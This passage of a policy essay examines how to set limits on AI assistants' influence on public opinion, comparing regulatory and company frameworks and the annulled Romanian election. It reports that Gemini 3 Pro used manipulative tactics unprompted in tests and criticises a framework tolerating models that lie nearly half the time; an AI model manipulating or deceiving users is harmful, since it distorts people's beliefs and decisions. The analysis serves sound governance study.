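Removing the tolerance of a tenth would not stop the rise. If all five assistants truly move opinion by 0.2 points and each measurement is typically off by 0.1, the highest of the five readings will average about 0.32. A newcomer that actually moves opinion by 0.32 will then look no worse than the assistants already on the market.

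This ratchet has already appeared in medicine. When researchers test a new drug by showing that it is not much worse than the last one, then use the new drug as the standard for the next, effectiveness can decline with each generation, a problem they call biocreep. American regulators cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant without a clinical trial because it was similar to earlier implants. The company recalled it in 2010, when data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

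A limit measured from a fixed baseline prevents a series of small increases from adding up to a large one. In 1977 the US Congress limited how far air pollution could rise above a starting level in places where the air was still clean, and pollution from every later factory counts toward the same limit. A regulator concerned with how AI assistants shift opinion could do the same by comparing the opinions of each new release's users with those of people using the assistants on sale in one named year, or of people who use none, and adding up the shifts from all releases.

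### Tipping points

Phosphorus can run off farmland into a shallow lake for years with little visible effect before algae take over and the water turns murky within a few seasons. The phosphorus usually has to fall well below the level at which the lake turned murky before the water clears again. A limit some way below the level that triggers the change is easy to defend, because almost everyone prefers the clear lake and restoring it is slow and expensive.

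Opinion could have a tipping point if people pass on what they hear. Suppose each person the assistant persuades then persuades r others on average, and each of those persuades r more. The total is then the original number divided by (1 − r), so the 100,000 become 200,000 if r is 0.5, 500,000 if it is 0.8, and a million if it is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the opinion keeps spreading until there is no one left to persuade. A survey that could measure r only to within 0.1 couldn't distinguish a national shift of 1 point from one of 2, so it would be least useful near the tipping point, where the regulator needed it.

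The evidence so far doesn't suggest that persuasion by chatbots accelerates in this way. Most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within months. But a decision people make in the meantime, such as a pension law passed by referendum, can't easily be undone. Under this rule, the limit would therefore tighten before a vote, much as France bans campaigning on the eve of polling day.

A tipping point is more plausible for people's ability to judge for themselves, since a generation that can't reason about politics unaided can't teach the next one to do it. But nobody knows where that point is, and people usually find such points only by crossing them. The rule also treats any harm short of the point as acceptable, which encourages each company to use up the remaining margin.

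### As far as practicable

Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") duty requires weighing the cost of each precaution against the risk it removes. A simpler approach leaves out the risk, so regulators don't need to measure the harm. Under the American Clean Water Act of 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency works out what an industry can achieve with the best available technology it can afford, and factories have to meet that standard whatever river they discharge into.

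Suppose the pension assistant's developer can halve the lean by retraining the model on more balanced answers, and the only further step is to refuse every question about pensions, which would leave Ruth with no help. A regulator who considers the first step practicable and the second excessive would set the limit at 0.1 points. This weighs Ruth's loss of help against a further reduction in the lean without putting a price on either. Someone who cared more about the referendum might reasonably have required the second step too.

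The weakness of this rule is that an assistant with three times as many users could comply by taking the same precautions and still cause three times the shift.

Comparing companies with their rivals can work in the public's favour if the limit is based on the best performers. For toxic air pollutants, American law bases the minimum standard for existing plants in a large industry on the average of the best-performing 12%. If five assistants moved opinion by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points, a limit set by the worst would allow 0.4 and a limit set by the best would allow 0.1. The limit would then fall as the best performer improved, although a company might hesitate to improve if it knew that the stricter limit would bind everyone, including itself. The regulator would also have to check that the best performer was fairer and not just less used for politics.

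### Bans on conduct

Bribing a voter is a crime even if the bribe doesn't change her vote, so courts don't have to estimate how many votes changed. A similar ban could forbid assistants from exploiting a user's personal fears on a political question. Ruth's assistant would break this ban even if her opinion never changed, while the pension assistant would not.

A ban works better for people, who can choose to obey it, than for a language model, whose answers vary between conversations. In the Google DeepMind studies, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative tactics even when nobody had told it to. A developer can make this rarer but probably can't eliminate it. In practice, the regulator has to set a tolerable rate, or punish only companies that intended the conduct or neglected to look for it.

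Still, of the six rules, a ban needs the least measurement, and the transcripts contain the evidence it needs. It is a good first safeguard, with a limit on the total shift as a second.

### Sharing a total among providers

Suppose the country sets the limit at 1 point a year, or 500,000 people, for all assistants together. Five providers are active and, for simplicity, nobody uses more than one. The table shows how many people's opinions each provider is allowed to change, with the percentage of its users in brackets.

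| Provider | Users | Equal shares | By number of users | One provider at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 million | 100,000 (0.5%) | 250,000 (1.25%) | 500,000 (2.5%) |
| B, the pension assistant | 10 million | 100,000 (1%) | 125,000 (1.25%) | 500,000 (5%) |
| C | 6 million | 100,000 (1.7%) | 75,000 (1.25%) | 500,000 (8.3%) |
| D | 3 million | 100,000 (3.3%) | 37,500 (1.25%) | 500,000 (16.7%) |
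| E | 1 million | 100,000 (10%) | 12,500 (1.25%) | 500,000 (50%) |
| Total | 40 million | 1 point | 1 point | 5 points |

In the last column, the regulator checks only whether each provider exceeds 1 point by itself. This is the easiest arrangement to run, but it allows five times the total the country chose. Provider E could convert half its users and stay within the limit.

Equal shares for each provider stay within the total limit but treat users unequally. E's users could be exposed to twenty times as much influence per head as A's. Each new provider would shrink the others' shares, and A could increase its allowance by splitting into two companies.

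Setting shares by number of users gives each user the same protection, which seems the fairest of the three methods. But a company that grows gets permission to influence more people, and the regulator has to decide who counts as a user. Someone who asks only for recipes adds to the provider's allowance without being exposed to any politics. Counting only people who ask about public affairs would be better, if companies can identify them from their logs.

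Another decision is whether opposite leans cancel out. If A moved 300,000 people towards the reform and B moved 300,000 away from it, overall national opinion would not change, although 600,000 people would have changed sides because of quirks in two products. Counting only the net shift would let B defend its slant as a correction of A's. Adding the shifts in both directions avoids this, but it penalises a provider that really is correcting a rival.

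Water law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a river still fails its quality standard after factories have met the technology rules, the Clean Water Act requires the state to calculate a total maximum daily load, the most of a pollutant that the river can receive while meeting the standard. The state then divides it:

Total load = shares for individual pipes + share for diffuse sources + margin of safety

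Most of the pipes belong to factories and sewage works, and each pipe's permit states its share of the limit. Diffuse sources include farm runoff and pollution from natural sources. The margin of safety covers uncertainty about how discharges affect the water, and states may also reserve a share for future growth. The Clean Water Act does not specify how to divide the load among the pipes, but EPA guidance lists more than a dozen methods, including equal amounts, equal concentrations and equal percentage cuts.

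For opinion, the diffuse sources would include models that people run on their own computers, where no provider sees the conversations. If the regulator set aside 100,000 people for these and 50,000 as a margin, the five providers would share the remaining 350,000, or 0.875% of their users. The pension assistant's share would fall from 125,000 to 87,500, so its 100,000 conversions, previously within the limit, would now exceed it.

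Water law is weakest on farm pollution, because the federal government has no power to enforce the farms' share of a limit against the farmers. In 2010 the EPA set a limit on total pollution in Chesapeake Bay that covered six states and the District of Columbia. The region missed its 2025 deadline for nitrogen, largely because farm runoff is hard to reduce. If much of the influence on opinion came from AI models outside any provider's control, a regulator would likewise have to choose between setting stricter limits for the companies it can reach and missing the total.

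### Margins, proof and undetectable harm

Toxicologists often set a safe dose for people by taking the highest dose that had no visible effect on animals and dividing it by 100. One factor of 10 allows for differences between animals and people, and another for unusually sensitive people. The factors are conventions, though experience has mostly supported them. A similar margin would make sense for persuasion, since people in different countries react differently to the same model. Dividing a 1-point limit by 10, for example, would give a limit of 0.1 points.

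The highest dose without a visible effect, however, tends to be higher in small studies because they are more likely to miss an effect. A rule that waits for a statistically significant shift has the same flaw. Many toxicologists now fit a curve to all the data instead, estimate the dose that causes a small chosen effect, such as 10% more tumours, and use the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval. Poor data then produce a stricter limit, as they do under the example limit in the first section.

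The example limit puts the burden of proof on the developer, as medicines law does with drug companies. For most consumer goods, the authorities have to show that a product is dangerous. Which is better depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, H the damage done by failing to act when it is, and C the damage done by acting when it isn't. Acting is worth it if

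p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

A limit can sensibly require weak evidence for a pause and strong evidence for a ban, because the probability of harm that justifies a response depends on how damaging the response is compared with the harm it would prevent. Delaying an update to the pension assistant for a month does little damage. If the possible harm is nine times greater, the regulator should act once its probability reaches 10%. If a response is three times as damaging as the harm, she should wait until the probability reaches 75%.

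Some harms will be too small to detect in any study that a company can afford. Suppose that each of the five providers compares 17,000 users with 17,000 non-users, which is enough to detect a shift of 1.5 points reliably, and none finds a shift. Chemists have the same difficulty when a pollutant reading is below what their instruments can detect. Some record zero, some record the detection limit, and some record half of it. Applied to the providers' results, with 40 million users, these conventions imply national shifts of 0, 1.2 and 0.6 points respectively. The country exceeds its 1-point limit only under the second convention.

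Radiation regulators extrapolate from the cancer risk at high doses, which is known largely from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, all the way to zero. If so, giving a million people 1 millisievert each, roughly the yearly limit for the public, would cause about 50 cancer deaths, on top of the 200,000 or more that would happen anyway. No study could detect so small an increase, but regulators take it into account when they set the limit.

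Nobody has shown that persuasion works in proportion to the dose, and the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues found no sign that it does. Until there is better evidence, the practical course is to limit something testers can detect, such as how much space an assistant gives to each side.

### Romania's annulled election

In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election without measuring how many votes had been affected. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had barely registered in the polls, had won the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. The court confirmed the result on 2 December after a recount. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative.

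The court's reasons were mostly about conduct. As summarized in the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the Romanian court held that social media algorithms had aggressively promoted one candidate, that his election material lacked legally required labels, and that his use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence had unfairly disadvantaged the other candidates. He had also declared that he spent nothing on his campaign. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, notes that the court contrasted this with the intelligence notes and the common knowledge that campaigns cost money. Foreign interference dominated the news, but President Nicușor Dan, who won the 2025 rerun, said in November 2026 that Russian influence was not the legal ground for the annulment, as Nitu (2026) reported in *Nicușor Dan,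 despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*.

Dan's office has defended the lack of a measurement. In a statement quoted in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026), it argued that the court had no need to "sociologically quantify" the campaign's effect, and that the distortion was evident because a candidate polling at 3% two weeks earlier had won 23%. This is weak evidence, because the jump shows that the polls missed something or that many voters decided late, but not how much of the change came from unlabelled videos and hidden money and how much from a message that voters liked. The argument again uses the present-day baseline and attributes every change since the last poll to a single cause.

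The case for acting is stronger if the test is whether the breaches could have changed the outcome. The Venice Commission, an advisory body of constitutional lawyers, supports that test in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It considers proof of an actual effect too high a hurdle, because officials can count lost ballots but not votes changed by a campaign. It still requires clearly established irregularities that raise genuine and objective doubts about the result. Some countries require only a possible effect, but the commission lists Romania among those that seem to require a probable one.

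The official results show how different the answers can be. Elena Lasconi came second and reached the final round by only 2,740 votes over Marcel Ciolacu. If the unlawful promotion took 2,740 more votes from Ciolacu than from her, it changed who reached the final. That is fewer than 1 in 3,000 of the votes cast, and an effect that small is hard to rule out. For Georgescu himself to have missed the final without the breaches, they would have to account for up to 350,000 of his 2.1 million votes, which may be true but needs evidence.

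OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024), an analysis from a Polish research institute, called the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful. In Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024), the legal scholar Bianca Selejan-Gutan noted that the court had not asked for the intelligence before its first ruling, although the authorities had already met to discuss it. She also blamed gaps in the law and slow institutions for letting the problem grow until second-round voting had begun. Later that month, Cenusa's *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* (2024) reported that tax investigators had traced campaign money to Romania's own governing liberals, who had apparently been trying to hurt a rival. Dan's office concedes that the evidence was incomplete when the court ruled, but maintains that later checks confirmed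 it.

The Venice Commission declined to judge the Romanian ruling, but its general standards raise questions about it. Under those standards, a court that acts on its own initiative should explain what evidence it relies on and why it believes the outcome may have changed, and it should never rely on classified intelligence alone. The intelligence notes in this case were public by the time of the ruling, but Georgescu complained that he had no chance to answer them. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his application without deciding whether the annulment was justified, because the European Convention's right to free elections covers legislative elections and normally not presidential ones.

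Annulling an election is about the most drastic response available. The Venice Commission wants it used only where it does less harm than letting the flawed result stand, which is close to the comparison of C and H above. The court had to weigh the harm of a distorted election against the harm to public trust from cancelling one, and it never stated a probability. Swissinfo reports election expert Parvu's view that the annulment itself spread Romanians' distrust of politicians to the electoral process.

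Earlier and milder steps would have needed much less proof. Unlabelled election videos were illegal whether or not they changed any votes, and the electoral authorities could have had them labelled or removed during the campaign. After the first round, the only remedy left required strong evidence about votes, and the court had two days to find it.

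## What AI developers and regulators have written down

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from its AI models "would be deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them, and to explain how it chose the thresholds. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below the thresholds.

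The commitments specify only one of the eight parts of a complete limit, the response to a breach. A company could base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. A company worried about a model's effect on public opinion could therefore have set a limit in points of opinion change. Instead, the companies mostly set thresholds for capabilities related to weapons, hacking and speeding up AI research.

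The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares eight large developers and lists published frameworks for five of them. It lists none for three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, although Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.

### The EU's rule for manipulation

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm that are specific to such models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They expected that part to apply to only about 5 to 15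 companies.

Every signatory's list includes four risks, whatever its own analysis finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

Under Measure 4.1 of the code, a company must define tiers for each risk. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company may also use other factors to define them, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use another criterion, except for the four risks on the fixed list.

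Under the exception, a developer that considers growing dependence on its assistant a systemic risk may limit that risk in whatever way fits, for example by the share of students who can still write an argument unaided. To limit manipulation, however, it has to start from the model's capabilities, even though the damage also depends on how many people are exposed and for how long. The drafters presumably wanted to stop companies from replacing a testable limit with a vague promise, which is a reasonable concern for weapons. For manipulation, the rule forces companies to use the kind of limit that researchers are least able to connect to the harm.

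A company could avoid much of this by adding the number of users to the criteria for its tiers. The code lists a model's reach among the things that can make a risk systemic, and the number of end users among the sources of risk, but Measure 4.1 doesn't require companies to use either in a tier.

The assistant that leans towards the pension reform might fall outside the code altogether, because an accidental lean is hard to call strategic and the model isn't enabling anybody to do anything. Ruth's assistant fits the description better, because she had no way of noticing what it was doing. But the code is about influence on large populations or powerful people, and Ruth is one person without much power.

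The code also lets the company set the maximum risk it will accept. The company must justify its risk tiers and leave a safety margin, but the margin need only be "appropriate", and a risk estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". The code uses "acceptable" as loosely as OpenAI's framework does.

Companies can also skip some duties, such as outside testing, if a new model is "similarly safe" to an older one. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the older model must normally have been through a full assessment. This is a good safeguard against each model becoming the standard for the next, since a model that skipped the full assessment can't later be used as the standard. But a model that was on the market before the code came out can also be the standard if its maker knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think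 its risks unacceptable. Nobody had measured how those older models affected opinion across a country, so for manipulation the absence of such grounds is very little evidence that the risks are acceptable.

After release, companies must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The report must say, at least roughly, when the incident started and ended, and identify the victims or affected group. The pension assistant's developer could name the year and the assistant's 10 million users, but it would file a report only if someone first regarded a year of slightly lopsided answers as an incident.

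### How companies have filled in the manipulation tier

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* to help companies follow the code. The draft has concrete tiers for most of the dangers. For example, a model reaches the first cyberattack tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The weapons tier refers to attacks that could kill more than 100 people. For harmful manipulation, the draft leaves the tier blank ("Risk tier: …"), with a note telling the reader to define a measurable one.

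METR's template left the manipulation tier blank in August 2025 and again in the November revision, although METR had by then added a second cyberattack tier at 40 hours. The only change to the manipulation entry was one more precaution, monitoring for large-scale political propaganda. METR suggests several others, such as publishing the model's standing instructions and not training it to influence users secretly. These are sensible rules about conduct, and developers can follow them without a tier. METR stresses that the template is an illustration and that it doesn't believe the precautions are enough.

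Another change in the template shows how tiers differ from the limits in earlier sections. In August a model reached the AI research tier if it could complete projects that take experts 8 hours, and in November the figure was 40 hours. METR gives no reason for the change, but the code requires at least one tier above the model's present level, so companies have to keep adding higher tiers as models improve. HSE's figure for major accidents, by contrast, stays the same when factories get bigger. A tier mostly marks the point at which a company must take more precautions.

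OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also leaves the manipulation tier undefined. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. This appears to fall short of the code, which requires both an estimate and a measurable tier. But the public document is a summary, and OpenAI may have given the AI Office more information.

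OpenAI argues that companies can best deal with manipulation by monitoring how people use a model after release. This argument has some force for influence operations, because writing a thousand fake letters from voters may take no more capability than writing a thousand real complaints to the council, so the company has to see who is asking and why. But this kind of monitoring is meant to find bad users. The pension assistant has none, so its developer could watch for them for years without noticing the assistant's lean.

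OpenAI once had a limit on persuasion. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models from low to critical. A model was "medium" if its writing was about as persuasive as typical human work, such as an article from a respected national outlet, and "high" if talking to it was like talking to a "world-class change agent". OpenAI would release only models rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion.

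By this scale, the models that out-argued world champion debaters in the 2026 contest would probably have been rated high, and their developers would have had to make them less persuasive before release. But OpenAI had dropped the category in April 2025. Marchetti (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, reports critics' complaint that OpenAI did so quietly. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI explained the change. A better complaint is that OpenAI removed a limit shortly before models were likely to cross it. However, nobody has shown that public opinion shifted sharply when models did cross it, which suggests that the limit was in the wrong place or measured the wrong thing.

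Anthropic also has two documents. According to Anthropic (2026), the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal duties, also covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of that framework listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but Anthropic added manipulation later. It probably did so because of the EU code, which mentions manipulation, while California's law doesn't. If so, the EU's fixed list has had some effect, even though it gives no figure.

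Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not manipulation. Meta declined to sign the EU code, though the AI Act still applies to the company.

xAI published a numerical limit for something close to manipulation. Under its August 2025 framework, it would accept a model for release if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own earlier answers under pressure. This limit has an endpoint, a unit and a maximum, and most of the other texts lack at least one of these. It is also very hard to defend, because it lets a model lie almost half the time and xAI did not tie the 50% to any estimate of how the lies would affect people.

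### Google's threshold and the test of Gemini 3 Pro

Google has gone furthest in writing a threshold for manipulation, which it announced in September 2025. The threshold is much narrower than the summary in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), which described it as covering models so persuasive that they can change users' beliefs, something chatbots already on sale could do.

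The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the change is reasonably likely to add harm "at severe scale". Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

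Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework doesn't define "substantially" or "severe", or list the high-stakes contexts. A 1-point shift in a referendum might be substantial to the losing side and negligible to an experimenter who is used to shifts of 13 points. In a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of GovAI, an AI governance research group, makes a similar complaint about the chemical and biological thresholds, where the only difference between "significant" and "severe" harm is the word used. The reviewer also thinks Google should justify its thresholds better and relies heavily on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

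Google defines the baseline for its threshold more clearly than most comparable texts do. It measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so the baseline doesn't move as models improve. But when Google decides whether a model over the threshold is safe enough to release, it also considers what other public models can do. If a rival model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may judge that its own model adds little risk. The level of risk it accepts can therefore still rise as other developers release such models.

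Google considers the number of users at the same late stage, only after a model has crossed a threshold. It rightly expects a small private release to be less risky than a public one, but under its framework a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk however many people use it.

In April 2026, Google added a lower level for some dangers to catch harm that is "significant but not severe". Weapons and models that might escape human control each have one, but manipulation does not yet. This is unfortunate, because a slow drift in opinion is much more likely to cause significant harm than severe harm.

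Google also recommends a level of security against model theft for each threshold. The level for manipulation is the same as for weapons and cyberattacks, and well below the level for models that could automate AI research. Google argues that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself, so tighter security isn't worth the harm to innovation. Slowness is a fair reason for weaker security, because there is time to respond to a theft, but a bad reason for less monitoring, since people are less likely to notice a slow harm. Google doesn't say what the social defences are or who should maintain them.

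Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested a model against the threshold. It recruited 610 people in the UK through an online platform. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that had instructions to win them over to a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read cards with common arguments for or against the same position. Google measured how far each person's opinion moved, and whether they would sign a petition or give money to a related cause.

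On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed people's views and behaviour significantly more than the cards did. It did not do significantly better than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the results were nowhere near its alert threshold, which it sets a little below the real threshold to give itself warning. The report doesn't give the value of the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the results were. By contrast, the report does give figures for cyberattacks. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold, and none of 13 harder ones.

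The study was also small. With groups of 421 and 189 people, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition. This estimate uses the same method as the earlier one for the pension assistant, adjusted for unequal group sizes. The study would usually miss the difference if a model persuaded 5 more people in every 100 than a set of cards did. This matters less if Google's threshold is meant to detect very large effects, but then it can't detect the effects that earlier sections found plausible.

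Google counted only outcome harm, reasoning that its framework is about capabilities. It also measured how often its models used manipulative tactics in conversations with a chatbot playing the user. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor, both when instructed to manipulate and when its task was only to help the user decide. Google said it would monitor this and look into further safeguards. The increase had no consequences under the threshold, and what happened to Ruth would have none either.

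Outside testers gave the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers. This result is weak evidence about whether an assistant that always answers politely causes harm.

Google has since linked the threshold to its nine studies of manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2026) described as the basis for testing its models. The results of those studies varied by subject and by country, so a test with only British participants can't show whether a model sold worldwide is below the threshold. In July 2026 Google DeepMind still listed the Gemini 3 Pro report as its only full safety report under the framework.

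### Bans and yearly assessments in EU law

Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned some uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. One ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator has to show that the technique distorted behaviour, but not that the company intended it to. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

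The last condition requires measurement, although this looks like the ban on conduct, which needed the least measurement of the six ways to choose a limit. If Ruth saved more for her old age after talking to her assistant, it would be hard to find the harm. If the assistant had frightened her into moving her savings to a fund that lost half its value, the ban would plausibly apply, and the harm would be a sum of money.

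A changed vote is also hard to fit under the ban. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission interprets significant harm mainly as physical, psychological, financial or economic. It also tells regulators to consider how many people a practice affects and whether its effects build up, which helps with harms that are small for each person. But someone who votes for a pension reform because of a lopsided answer hasn't obviously suffered any of the four kinds of harm. The harm is to the country, but the ban refers to harm to a person or a group of persons.

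The AI Act treats systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk and places extra duties on their developers. The pension assistant's developer never intended it to do this, so the provision doesn't apply to it either.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

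The DSA has no capability test, so it covers even a simple ranking algorithm if enough people use it. It also deals with exposure better than the AI code does. The code gives outside evaluators access to the model, while the DSA has allowed vetted researchers to request internal data from platforms since October 2025. In principle, those researchers could study who saw what and whether it influenced them.

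But the law doesn't define civic discourse, choose a unit for it or set a maximum. The first assessments, which the platforms published in November 2024, generally graded risks by likelihood and severity, then described the moderation, labels and fact-checks already in place. A coalition of civil society groups that reviewed the assessments complained that they contained too little data for an outsider to check the grades and paid too little attention to the design of the services. If a company rates its effect on elections as "medium" without saying what it is measuring, its severity scale consists only of labels.

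Regulators have reacted mostly to things they can verify. In May 2024 the Commission ordered Microsoft to hand over documents about the risk that generative AI features in Bing would mislead voters. In December 2024, eleven days after the Romanian court annulled the election, the Commission opened a formal case against TikTok over its handling of election risks. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for a misleading verification badge, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers. None of these actions required the Commission to show that public opinion had changed.

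Chatbots may come under the same regime. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well over the threshold at which the Commission can designate a service. If the Commission designates the feature, OpenAI would have to assess its effects on civic discourse every year, while the AI code would apply to the model behind it.

### The texts against the eight parts

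| Part | EU code on manipulation | Google's threshold | AI Act ban | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Distorted beliefs or behaviour | Changed beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Negative effects on civic discourse and elections |
| Unit | Left to the company | None stated | None | None |
| Baseline | None | A world without generative AI | The same person without the technique | None |
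| Population | Large populations or important decision-makers | People who talk to the model | Any person or group | People in the EU |
| Period | None | The course of the conversations | None | One year |
| Maximum | Left to the company | "Severe scale", undefined | "Significant harm" | None |
| Required certainty | A safety margin of no stated size | An unpublished alert threshold | "Reasonably likely" | "Actual or foreseeable" |
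| Response to a breach | Withhold the model or add safeguards and reassess | Add safeguards, and argue in writing that they are enough | Fine, and an end to the practice | Reduce the risk; fine for failing to |

These texts all specify an endpoint and a response, but none gives a unit of measurement with a figure. California's definition of catastrophic risk gives figures but leaves out nearly all the diffuse harms.

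Raman and colleagues at Berkeley tried to help companies fill such gaps. Their 2025 recommendations treat persuasion and manipulation as one of eight categories of risk, and misinformation is one of their worked cases. They advise companies to aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because waiting for complete data would leave them without thresholds while models improve. They also advise comparing each model with a suitable base case. This advice is useful for misinformation, because the number of false statements matters much less than how many of them people would have encountered and believed without the model. However, it doesn't supply the missing figure, and companies would still face all the problems of choosing a baseline.

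### Capability as a stand-in for harm

The best argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test a model before anyone uses it. A breach of a limit on changes in public opinion can be detected only after opinion has changed, and sometimes only after the vote. If anyone can download a model, testing it before release may be the only chance to intervene, because nobody will see the conversations afterwards. A capability test also requires no polling, and a regulator can run the same test on every company's model.

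For weapons, capability is a good stand-in for harm because it limits how much harm a model can do. A model that can't explain how to culture a pathogen won't help anyone do so, however many people ask. Capability doesn't limit the harm from persuasion in the same way, because a model with a weak effect on each person can have a large effect on a country if enough people use it.

For comparison with the pension assistant, a hypothetical debating app argues whichever side its user picks. In this example, the country has 50 million adults and the regulator's threshold is a 10-point shift in a persuasion test.

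| | Debating app | Pension assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shift when told to persuade | 14 points | 8 points |
| Lean when nobody tells it to persuade | None | 1 point a year |
| Users | 500,000 | 10 million |
| Result of the capability test | Over the threshold | Under the threshold |
| Shift in national opinion in a year | About zero | 0.2 points |

The regulator would block the harmless product and approve the other. The debating app is still dangerous if misused, since a campaign could rent it and use it on voters, and Google and OpenAI have mostly had this danger in mind. It is a mistake to treat a threshold for this kind of misuse as a threshold for all harmful influence.

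One repair is to work backwards from a limit on the outcome, much as scientists worked backwards from trout to acid rain:

Largest tolerable shift per person = national limit ÷ share of adults exposed

With a national limit of 0.5 points, a model that 10% of adults consult about politics could have a lasting effect of at most 5 points on each of them. If 40% consulted it, the figure would fall to 1.25 points. The threshold would tighten as more people used the model, so one that passed at launch could fail two years later without changing. The EU code would allow a tier of this kind.

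The formula assumes the worst case, in which the model argues the same side with everyone. On the earlier estimates, an openly persuasive conversation leaves a shift of 8.4 points after a month. A limit of 0.5 points would then allow only about 6% of adults to have such conversations, less than the share of Americans who already ask chatbots about elections. Hardly any of those election conversations argue for one side, so the formula would rule out products that do no harm.

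This is a reason to test for a political lean directly, by repeating the same political questions as an outside auditor would. A developer can also do that before release, and the pension assistant would fail such a test even though its capability is unremarkable. The ease of testing is therefore a reason to test before release, and it supports a limit on a model's tendencies as strongly as one on its capabilities. METR's template already mentions political bias as something companies should consider, and the EU code allows tendencies to count towards a tier.

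Tests before release cannot show how many people will come to rely on a model, or how small effects add up over several years and successive versions. Measuring these takes usage records and repeated surveys, which the DSA could require from the largest services each year. A developer of a new assistant with few users could reasonably start with the tests alone and add the surveys once the assistant has enough users that a slight political lean could decide a vote.

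## Who should set the limit, and how

Suppose two members of a regulator's board read the same study of the pension assistant and accept its finding that the assistant moves national opinion by 0.2 points a year. One calls this a scandal, because a quirk of training could decide a country's pension law. The other replies that newspapers move opinion further and that a strict limit would deprive millions of people of a useful adviser. A larger study won't settle the argument, because they agree on the size of the effect and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

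Measurement also depends on such choices. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this holds whenever scientists accept a hypothesis. Somebody has to make these choices, and people who would have chosen differently need a reason to go along with them.

### What makes a decision legitimate

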